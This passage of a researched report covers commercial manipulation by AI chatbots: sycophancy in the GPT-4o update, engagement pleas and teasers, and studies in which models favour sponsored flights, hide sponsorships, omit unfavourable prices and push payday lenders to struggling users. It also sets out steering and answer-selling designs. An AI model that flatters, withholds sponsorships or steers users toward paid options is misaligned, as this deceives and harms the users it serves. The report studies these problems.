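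Emotional language may also prolong conversations even when the user isn't trying to leave. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) attributes one kind of addiction partly to chatbots that act as if they had a stake in the relationship, for example by mentioning "the love that we shared". In the chat logs that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This correlation doesn't show that the chatbot's language prolonged the conversations, because either the user or the chatbot could have sent the romantic message, and a user who enjoys romantic conversation is likely both to start one and to continue it.

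### Written by designers or learned in training

The farewell audit recorded the apps' replies but did not establish what caused them. A designer could have written an instruction to keep users talking. The model could also have learned to plead because the company trained it on longer conversations, or from fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay. On some apps, another user may be responsible. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a user had based the character that threatened suicide on a mentally ill character in a book, and the farewell audit drew popular characters at random from PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai.

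Any of these causes would produce the same sentence. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to see the operator's instructions and training data, or run the model without the instructions. De Freitas and colleagues do not settle which cause is responsible, and do not claim that designers know how often their apps do this.

At least one of the audited companies has selected replies for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai trained a second model on users' reactions to its chatbot, so nobody had to specify what an engaging reply looks like. The chatbot generated several possible replies, and the second model rejected those it scored as less engaging. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Yet two years later Chai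 had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five commercial apps, so either this kind of selection does not reliably produce pleas or Chai had changed its methods by then.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has explained in more detail how a similar process went wrong in ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

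OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

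An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks ChatGPT to assess her business plan, which is poor. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, so the candid answer leads by 0.3. A new signal with a weight of 0.4 scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher, which cuts the lead by 0.16 to 0.14. If a second new signal has the same scores and weight, the total reduction is 0.32, which is more than the original lead, and training starts to reward flattery. A company that tested each new signal separately would have missed the problem.

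OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. By Sunday, 27 April, early usage and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before each conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

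OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user tests look good, to let volunteers try some updates first, and to announce even small changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Weighing long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it may help less with a user who has grown attached to the chatbot and says she is very satisfied.

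This explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company calls it an early assessment. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. Nobody had to intend the flattery for the update to produce it, and OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time.

The same process could teach a companion chatbot to plead. Suppose an operator rewards each reply by the number of messages that follow. Based on the experiment with Jessie, a neutral farewell would score 0.23 and "one more thing" 3.60. Training would favour the second reply even if everyone at the company found it embarrassing.

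### Cliffhangers in ChatGPT

Early in 2026, users noticed that ChatGPT had begun ending its answers with teasers, much like the "one more thing" reply. TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* reports that in mid-March OpenAI released an update to reduce this "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". Some people suspected that the model had learned the habit through reinforcement learning, the way GPT-4o had apparently learned to flatter.

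An online post, *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon*, tested that idea by running the models without a system prompt. Asking how to rake a yard had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website, but it produced none in 450 runs across several GPT-5 models. On the website, the teasers had apparently appeared in several models at once, and the post's author could still get them on 16 March but not on 17 March. A company can change the system prompts of several models in an afternoon, but retraining them all takes much longer.

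The teasers therefore most likely came from an instruction that OpenAI wrote. The test does not show the instruction's wording, and OpenAI may not have asked for cliffhangers. A request to suggest a useful next step might have been enough if the models had already learned that a teaser is a good way to offer one.

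## Shopping assistants paid to favour a product

The operator of a shopping assistant earns more when users buy. When a user asks which flight or laptop would suit her, some answers bring the operator more money than others, because a seller has paid for promotion or offers a higher commission. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* reports that the search company Perplexity began experimenting with advertising in 2024, that Microsoft added it to Copilot a few months later, and that it now appears in Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus. An operator can keep advertisements apart from the advice, as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT, or put the promotion into the advice itself, where users will find it harder to spot.

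### Choosing by value or by mistake

In the commission example, the operator had one product to sell. An assistant with a large catalogue can also choose which product to mention. *Steering Fallible Consumers* (Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi, 2023) models how this affects a buyer who makes mistakes. Each product has a true value to her, v, after subtracting the price. She perceives its value as v + m, where m is her mistake, and buys if this perceived value is high enough. An intermediary shows her one product and earns a fixed commission if she buys it, so it picks the one she seems most likely to buy, based on its data. The effect on this naive user depends on whether the data are about v (value-based steering) or m (mistake-based steering).

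Suppose every product costs £20. A quarter are worth £30 to a particular user and the rest are worth £10. She judges 80% of products correctly, overrates 10% by £15 and underrates 10% by £15, and these rates are the same for both kinds of product. She buys anything that seems worth more than £20.

| What the intermediary shows her | Chance that she buys | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
| A random product | 30% | £1.50 |
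| A product worth £30 to her | 90% | £9.00 |
| A product she overrates | 100% | −£5.00 |

Both kinds of steering raise sales, but mistake-based steering raises them more and leaves the shopper worse off than a random choice would. She buys every product she overrates, and three-quarters of those are not worth the price. If she knew how the intermediary chose, she could subtract £15 from her estimate, buy only the products worth the price and gain £2.50 on average.

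With fixed prices, her average loss cannot exceed £5 in this example, the loss from buying a random product. There is no such limit if the price can rise with her mistake. Suppose the intermediary finds a product that she overrates by £m and also sets its price (ignoring the seller's costs). Even a bad product seems worth £(10 + m) to her, so the intermediary charges that much and she always buys. It would earn less by charging £(30 + m) and selling only the good products. Products are worth £15 to her on average, so her average loss is £(m − 5), which is £10 if she overrates the product by £15 and £95 if she overrates it by £100.

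An intermediary that knows v but not m has to price more carefully. Suppose it finds a product worth £200 to the shopper. If it charges £200, it loses the sale one time in ten, when she underrates the product, and earns £180 on average. If it charges £185, she always buys and gains £15.

Mistake-based steering can also do good when people buy too little of something. Heidhues and colleagues give the example of life insurance, since many working-age people have too little coverage. A broker who pushes policies that merely look attractive may still leave customers better off.

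### What a sales test rewards

An operator can use its users' mistakes to steer them without deliberately looking for those mistakes. For example, it might randomly show users one of two descriptions of the same product and keep the one that sells more. The product's true value is the same in both groups, so Heidhues and colleagues argue that the test can only reveal something about users' mistakes in judging that value. Their example is Microsoft's search engine Bing, which moved some of its advertisements' text into the title and raised its annual revenue by more than $100 million.

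The better-selling description might be the clearer one, if users had been underrating the product. But the test counts a sale the same way whether the new wording corrected a mistake or caused one. A test that compares products instead of descriptions selects for v + m, the sum of value and mistake. To steer by value alone, an operator would need to measure something closer to v, such as buyers' satisfaction a year later. Heidhues and colleagues admit that their conclusions about real companies are somewhat speculative, because there is little evidence on how companies steer.

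Conversations can supply both kinds of data. A user who explains what she needs reveals a lot about v. Heidhues and colleagues expect steering to help users more when it relies only on users' own searches and stated interests. But her messages may reveal what she doesn't understand. In one of the paper's examples, an intermediary recommends a credit card with complex fees to someone whose messages show that she knows little about finance.

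Letting users opt out of steering may not protect them, because products seem better to a naive user when steering is on. If she tried the assistant with and without steering, she would probably conclude that steering helps her find things she likes.

### What models do with a hint about sponsors

An operator that builds an assistant on a language model can ask it to favour a product with a single sentence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models respond to such requests. In the main test, the system prompt describes the model as a booking assistant on a travel website that has sponsorship deals with three airlines. The prompt suggests favouring these airlines but does not require it. A user wants to fly to Mumbai, and the model can offer two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored one costs $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The user's job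 and circumstances hint at whether he is rich or poor.

The researchers tested 23 models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, user wealth and reasoning mode (answering directly or reasoning first). They then tested smaller sets of models in related situations. Altogether, the tests covered seven ways a sponsor's interests can conflict with the user's.

| Situation | What the models did |
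|---|---|
| The sponsored flight costs about twice as much | Most models recommended it more often than not. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. |
| The user asks to book a different airline | GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight anyway in up to 94% of trials. |
| The model compares the two flights | Grok 4.1 Fast made the sponsored one sound better about 95% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 almost never. |
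| The sponsored flight's price is unfavourable | Models left out the price in 21% of cases on average. |
| The user does not know about the sponsorship | Models failed to disclose it in 65% of cases on average. |
| The user asks for help with a maths problem | Every model solved it, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a paid study service in 47% of answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and GPT-5.1 in none. |
| The user is in serious financial trouble | All models except Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a sponsored payday lender more than 60% of the time. |

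Models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed rich and 49% of those who seemed poor. Reasoning before answering widened the gap, raising the rate for rich users by 17.5 percentage points and lowering it for poor users by about 9, although the drop could be due to chance. Rich travellers got nothing for the extra several hundred dollars, though the money arguably matters less to them.

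When Wu and colleagues varied the website's commission and the user's wealth, most models responded to wealth but less consistently to the commission, so they were not simply trying to earn as much as possible for the website. They seem to have followed the hint by default and held back when the price would obviously hurt the user. Even so, when the user had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models recommended the expensive one in 21% of trials.

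The researchers found no false statements about either flight. The models misled users mainly by omission. Avoiding biased comparisons did not make a model more open about sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight as better, but when it mentioned that flight, it nearly always omitted that the airline was a sponsor.

An operator can't always make an assistant fair by telling it to be. When the prompt told models to consider only the customer's interests, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still recommended it some of the time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases in more than 90% of trials.

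Developers have since replaced the leading models in this study, and no one seems to have tested their late-2026 successors in the same situations. The successors are more capable, but that may not make them treat users better. Larger models treated users much better than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

The closest test of recent assistants is *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ordinary product advice. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 shopping questions from real users, three times each. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The products often changed when a question was repeated. The audit did not test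 for paid influence, so it cannot show whether any of these assistants favours sponsors.

ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's programming interface, which developers use to build products, had on average only 12% of their displayed web sources in common for the same question. Tests like those of Wu and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT itself tells shoppers, though they are a reasonable guide to what a travel website might get if it built an assistant on one of these models.

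### What the rates depend on

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with ten models that anyone can download, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from the original set. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to users who seemed rich. The pattern holds for a mostly new group of models, but the exact rates are much less certain.

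One reason is that both teams used another language model to judge the replies. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. In an early attempt, the measured rate was only 4.7%, because they had limited the judge's output so tightly that it ran out of space before giving a verdict.

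The results on disclosure are the least reliable. In another early attempt, the judge could read the tested model's private reasoning as well as its reply. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as disclosure to the user. Measured concealment was therefore 3%, compared with the roughly 96% suggested by the original study. Even after Maier and colleagues fixed this, one judge found concealment in 5% of replies, while the other two found it in about a third.

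They also report that one coefficient in their statistical analysis of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, is close to the original 0.86. This probably means little, because the two figures seem to be on different scales. The original study's values for that coefficient all lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that they are probabilities, while the new figure corresponds to a probability of about 69%. A comparison within the new data is more convincing. Raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by at most 7 percentage points, whereas raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points.

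Maier and colleagues then let the user push back, which the original study had not done. They added one of four short requests to the user's message.

| The user's request | Sponsored recommendations, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
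| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

When asked for a table, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o never recommended the sponsored flight in 200 trials. The result for the ten models was between 1% and 2% regardless of the judge. By comparison, telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer reduced its rate from 45% to 26%.

The table may not be the main reason that request works, because the request also includes an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which works nearly as well alone. That instruction is easy to give when two flights differ mainly in price. A user choosing a laptop or a mattress may not know which features to compare, and the assistant could still influence her through what it puts in the table. A naive user would also see no reason to make such a request.

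None of this helps a user who doesn't know what to compare the product with, such as the one in financial trouble. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 of their trials, and the ten other models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of a lender as promotion, even a warning against it. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that such warnings inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that.

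### What the advice does to buyers

These tests don't show whether people follow the models' recommendations. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants discussed two products with an assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers told the assistant not to lie. It asked participants what they wanted and subtly promoted one of the products, chosen at random.

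About 36% of participants would have chosen the other product if the assistant had promoted that one instead. About 39% did not notice any steering. Of these, 76% chose product A when the assistant promoted A, and 31% chose A when the assistant promoted B. Among those who did notice, the figures were 67% and 37%. Noticing may have helped participants resist a little, though people who notice steering may already be harder to persuade.

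The purchases in this experiment were imaginary, and every participant's assistant favoured one of the products. Werner and colleagues therefore could not compare steered buyers with people who got neutral advice, or tell how many buyers ended up with a product that suited them less.

People also seem to like answers that contain hidden advertisements. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that inferred users' interests from their messages and worked relevant products into its replies. In the study, 179 people used it for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and others saw replies with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

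Participants rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements. Those who saw labelled advertisements found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, although about half of them said they had not noticed the link. Very few clicked on it, and more people asked the chatbot why it was mentioning a product or told it to stop. Each combination of model and advertising had only about 30 participants, and the study measured opinions, not purchases. But an operator that used user ratings to decide whether to label advertisements would probably drop the label.

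A larger experiment used choices that participants believed were real. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

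| How the software promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade users to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and to hide that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

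(Accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.)

Talking to a chatbot alone made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. The five models were about equally effective. With warnings and labels, the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Chatbots could hide the persuasion, but people then chose sponsored books about a third less often.

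The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about others. They also used more emotional language about sponsored books and added more warnings about the rest. Salvi and colleagues found that sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot played down the alternatives, either with warnings or with flat descriptions. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the users who prompted them may have been easier to persuade anyway.

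The software chose the sponsored books at random, so the persuasion was not based on which books would suit a particular reader. In the terms of Heidhues and colleagues, the persuasion raised m without improving v. To measure how much participants valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction.

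Another interpretation is that most participants did not care much about the book they had picked, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar even though the average book cost $7.40. People may be easier to steer between books they hardly want than between things they will pay for, such as flights or mattresses. Participants also made the decision before reading anything, so they could not yet have discovered their mistakes.

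The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. It barely changed among people who had used the search engine. Operators may therefore lose some sales if users notice the steering, but few people in this experiment noticed it.

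### Steering through questions

An assistant can also steer a user without praising any option. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models an assistant that influences the user only through the order of its clarifying questions. Each question divides the remaining options into groups, such as casual and fine dining for restaurants. The user does not know what each option is worth to her, but she can tell how much she would like each group on average. She picks the best group, and the questions continue until one option is left.

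Suppose an assistant can book four hotels.

| Hotel | Operator's commission | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 0 |

The assistant asks whether she would like A or something else. A is worth 6 to her and the other three are worth 4.67 on average, so she takes A. The operator earns 4, and she never finds out about C, which she would have taken if the assistant had offered it first. She chose the group that seemed best at every step, the assistant told her nothing false, and there is no sponsored description to label.

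Steering through questions can leave the user with a much worse hotel than her best option, but Banchio and colleagues prove that she can never end up with one worth less to her than the average of the whole list. The average here is 5, so no series of questions could lead her to B or D. She has no such protection under mistake-based steering.

The assistant's difficulty is that it does not know what she values. Whatever fixed order it uses, some users will turn down the lucrative options and end up with one that pays little. Banchio and colleagues show that the assistant does best to offer one option at a time and to choose randomly which to offer first. If it offers a hotel first with probability p, it secures at least this share of that hotel's commission, in cases where that is the most it could have earned:

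p + (1 − p) × (lowest commission / this hotel's commission)

The assistant sets the probabilities to maximise the smallest of these shares. Here it should offer A first 60% of the time and B first 40% of the time, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/4 and 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/2 both equal 0.7. On average, it then earns at least 70% of what it could have earned if it had known her tastes. It doesn't need to offer C or D first, since they pay the minimum anyway.

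The model is based on the assumption that the user takes each question at face value. A user who suspected that the assistant offers lucrative hotels first might say "something else" even when A sounded good. If the user can leave, the assistant also has to vary its recommendations more to keep her.

Banchio and colleagues, who did much of this work at Google Research, mention that the operator's separate aim could be safety, fairness or exposing users to a balance of perspectives instead of money. If the first column of the hotel table showed fire-safety scores instead of commissions, the same question would lead the user to the safest hotel and away from the one she would have liked most. The researchers call the paper a theoretical exercise and say that operators should steer conversations only with the utmost care.

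## Advertising in ChatGPT

The chatbots that Salvi and colleagues tested mixed promotion into their advice, and few readers could identify the sponsored books. OpenAI instead sells labelled advertisements that appear below ChatGPT's answers, and it promises that they do not affect the answers. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and few of them could tell if OpenAI broke that promise.

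### The first year

In October 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising in AI chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test advertisements on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. The test began in the United States on 9 February and included only logged-in adults, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

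OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot* cites a Reuters report that within six weeks OpenAI had over 600 advertisers and was earning advertising revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. In May, OpenAI let businesses buy advertisements without going through its sales staff. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) adds that advertisers could now pay per click instead of per view, and no longer had to spend at least $50,000.

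OpenAI announced advertising pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea in May. It added 31 European countries in August, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) states that the company had tens of thousands of advertisers and an annualised revenue of $1 billion by the end of that month. The programme covered 89 countries by late October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

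The $1 billion figure is annualised, meaning it extends the current pace over a whole year, so OpenAI had not yet earned that much from advertising. That pace is about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. The average for people who see ads must be higher, because some users pay for a plan without ads and others live where OpenAI had not yet introduced them. By comparison, a Go subscriber pays $96 a year.

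### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI published five principles with its January announcement. Advertising must support the company's mission, which includes making AI more accessible. OpenAI says that advertisers cannot see conversations and that it never sells them users' data. It also says that users can turn off personalisation and delete the data used for it, and that they always have a way to avoid advertisements altogether.

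The fourth principle, answer independence, reads "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and OpenAI says it optimises those answers for helpfulness. Under the fifth, on long-term value, OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI's promise about time spent removes a temptation that social media companies face, but it doesn't cover the number of replies users read. OpenAI sells ad space below replies, so its ad income depends on that number rather than on minutes spent. A teaser at the end of an answer, like those ChatGPT produced in early 2026, tends to prompt another question and so create another ad space to sell, whatever the reason for the teaser.

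OpenAI also restricts where advertisements can appear. It shows none to accounts that belong to under-18s or that it predicts do. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, exclude conversations that show grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. Most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested suggested a payday lender to a user in financial trouble. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should show such a user no advertisements.

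The software first has to recognise that a conversation is sensitive. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how ChatGPT can tell which of the billions of personal questions people send it are sensitive. A user who asks for the cheapest way to borrow $400 by Friday may be in serious trouble or just waiting for her salary.

### How the system picks an advertisement

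Two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described ChatGPT's ad system on 21 October 2026 in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, which Targeted News Service republished. EconoTimes summarises the steps.

Software first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses these to find closely matching advertisements. A language model then reads the conversation and proposes candidates. Further checks remove duplicates, advertisements that are ineligible, irrelevant or unlikely to interest the user, and those whose advertisers have used up their budgets. An auction, not the language model, determines which advertisement appears and what the advertiser pays. A final check removes anything that is inappropriate or arrives too late, and a different model writes a neutral introduction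 to the advertisement.

The advertising system runs on separate services, models and code from those that write the reply. If it is delayed or fails, the reply is not held up. This detail is more informative than the promise itself, because a reply that can go out before the auction ends can hardly be tailored to the winner.

Advertising could still influence ChatGPT's answers through training. Suppose OpenAI trained ChatGPT on a signal that happened to rise with advertising revenue. ChatGPT might then suggest a cookery class more often and a walk less often when asked how to spend a free Saturday, because more companies want to advertise next to a conversation about classes. Running advertising on separate servers would not prevent this, since the influence would come from training and not from any particular advertisement. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it trains ChatGPT this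 way, and doing so would break its promise to optimise for helpfulness.

### The auction

OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. The page does not give the formula, but in the usual version of such an auction, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score, shows the advertisement with the highest result, and charges the winner the lowest bid that would still have won.

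Suppose a user is planning a camping trip and three businesses want to reach her.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Campsite | $3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Luggage shop | $4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The campsite wins even though it bid the least. It needed a score of 2.0 to beat the hotel chain, so it pays 2.0 / 0.9, or about $2.22, per click.

This rule gives advertisers a reason to bid what a click is worth to them. If a click is worth $3 to the campsite, a higher bid would not change what it pays, and a bid below $2.22 would lose it a click worth having. The hotel chain could win by bidding more than $6.75, but it would then pay $6.75 for a click worth $5 to it. OpenAI therefore learns from the bids what advertisers are willing to pay. Mechanism designers look for this property, which they call incentive compatibility.

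Relevance weighting also earns OpenAI more in this case, so OpenAI has reason to prefer the campsite even without special concern for its users. Suppose the relevance score is the number of clicks an advertisement gets per 100 showings. The campsite then earns OpenAI about $2.00 per 100 showings, from 0.9 clicks at $2.22 each. If OpenAI ignored relevance and took the highest bid, the hotel chain would win and pay the next bid of $4 per click, but its 0.4 clicks would earn only $1.60.

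The user sees an advertisement related to her trip, and an irrelevant advertiser can't easily buy the spot. An advertiser with a relevance of 0.1 would have to bid more than $27 for it. This serves her better than an auction on price alone.

But an advertisement can be relevant without being good for her. OpenAI says its system selects advertisements on "expected relevance and outcomes" and aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users. The outcomes it can easily record are clicks and purchases, and in most campaigns advertisers now pay per click or aim for results such as sales. Clicks and purchases do not distinguish good products from overrated ones, so a campsite with flattering photographs can score as well as a pleasant one. The free site down the road might suit her best, but it does not advertise, so it is not in the auction.

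The weighting also ranks only the available advertisements, so the best candidate wins even if it scores poorly, unless OpenAI sets a minimum score. The relevance check in the October account presumably acts as a minimum, but MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) suggests that it let many poor matches through in August. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI has since turned to two advertising-technology companies to fill empty spaces. More bidders should improve the best match, though some of those spaces may have been empty because no suitable advertisement was available.

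### Advertisements, fewer messages or a subscription

Users of the free plan who dislike advertisements can turn them off and accept fewer free messages each day, or pay for Plus or Pro. OpenAI presents this as a choice, which it is, but economists would also call it a screening mechanism, a menu designed so that people reveal what they are like by what they pick. OpenAI cannot see how much a user dislikes advertisements or how much she would pay, but it can offer options that appeal to different people.

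Here are three invented users, with a paid plan at an invented price of $20 a month. The figures show what each option is worth to them per month. For the free plan with advertisements, the second number is how much the advertisements annoy them. (The example leaves out Go, which costs less but carries advertisements.)

| User | Free, with advertisements | Free, fewer messages, no advertisements | Paid, no advertisements |
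|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, a student who uses ChatGPT every day | 12 − 2 = $10 | $5 | 18 − 20 = −$2 |
| Ben, who asks two questions a week and hates advertisements | 4 − 3 = $1 | $4 | 5 − 20 = −$15 |
| Chloe, a lawyer who uses it all day | 25 − 10 = $15 | $8 | 60 − 20 = $40 |

Ana keeps the advertisements, Ben accepts fewer messages, and Chloe pays OpenAI $20. OpenAI earns advertising revenue from Ana, and Ben costs it very little because he hardly uses the service.

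The lower message limit keeps Ana from turning off advertisements. If she could turn them off and keep all her messages, she would, because that option would be worth $12 to her, and OpenAI would earn nothing from her. To prevent this, OpenAI has to make the option with fewer messages worth less than $10 to her. The limit may also reduce computing costs, but it would be useful to OpenAI even if messages cost nothing.

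A menu like this can give an operator a reason to make its cheaper options worse. Chloe would pay OpenAI up to $45 to avoid advertisements. If more annoying advertisements made avoiding them worth another $5 to her, OpenAI could charge her up to $50. Ana limits this, because she would switch to fewer messages once avoiding the advertisements was worth more than $7 to her. An operator with many users like Chloe and few like Ana might still profit from irritating advertisements.

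All three users do at least as well as they would without ChatGPT, so the participation constraint holds. But compared with a free plan with the same allowance and no advertisements, Ana is $2 worse off, while Ben and Chloe lose nothing. The menu sorts people by wealth as well as taste, so if Ana had Chloe's income, she might pay to avoid the advertisements too.

### Designs that sell the answer

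Economists and computer scientists have proposed ways for an operator to go further and sell influence over the reply itself. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reviews these proposals. In some, the software selects an advertisement for each part of an answer based on the advertisement's bid and relevance. In others, advertisers state how much they like several possible replies, and the software chooses a reply that reflects those preferences. In still others, the software writes an answer without advertising and then inserts a product.

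The most radical version, by Duetting and colleagues, holds an auction for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token and drawing one. In this design, each advertiser has its own model, and the auction blends the models' probabilities according to the advertisers' bids.

Suppose the next word in an answer about a trip to the coast will be "fly" or "drive". An airline's model gives "fly" a 60% chance, and a car-hire company's model gives it 10%. If the airline bids $2, the car-hire company bids $1, and the system takes a simple average weighted by bid, the chance of "fly" is (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1) / 3, or about 43%. If the airline doubles its bid, the chance rises to 50%. Either way, the user reads an ordinary sentence with no sponsored passage to label, because the payment only changed the probability of each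 word.

An operator that sold answers like this would have to worry about users who stop believing them. A design can build in that worry as a credibility constraint, which limits paid influence to the amount at which a user who knew about it would still follow the advice. Suppose honest advice is worth $10 to a user and paid advice costs her $15. If the operator sells a share s of its answers, she gains

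10(1 − s) − 15s

on average by following them. This is positive as long as s is below 40%. At the limit, the operator sells two answers in five and the user gets nothing out of the advice, as in the commission example. Answer independence sets s at zero and leaves her with the full $10.

Here too, the limit protects only users who know the policy. If the operator sells 60% of its answers but a user believes it sells 10%, she follows the advice and loses $5 on average.

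Companies have been more cautious than the theorists. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product, as of May 2026, that openly auctions a place in the generated text. Microsoft puts advertisements below Copilot's answers, with an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation. Google can place advertisements within its AI Overviews as well as above and below them. Perplexity says that companies cannot pay to appear among its product listings. According to Qiu and Mei, one reason for this caution is that once payment affects how an answer is written, the line between answer and advertisement becomes hard to find, disclose or audit.

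### Early evidence

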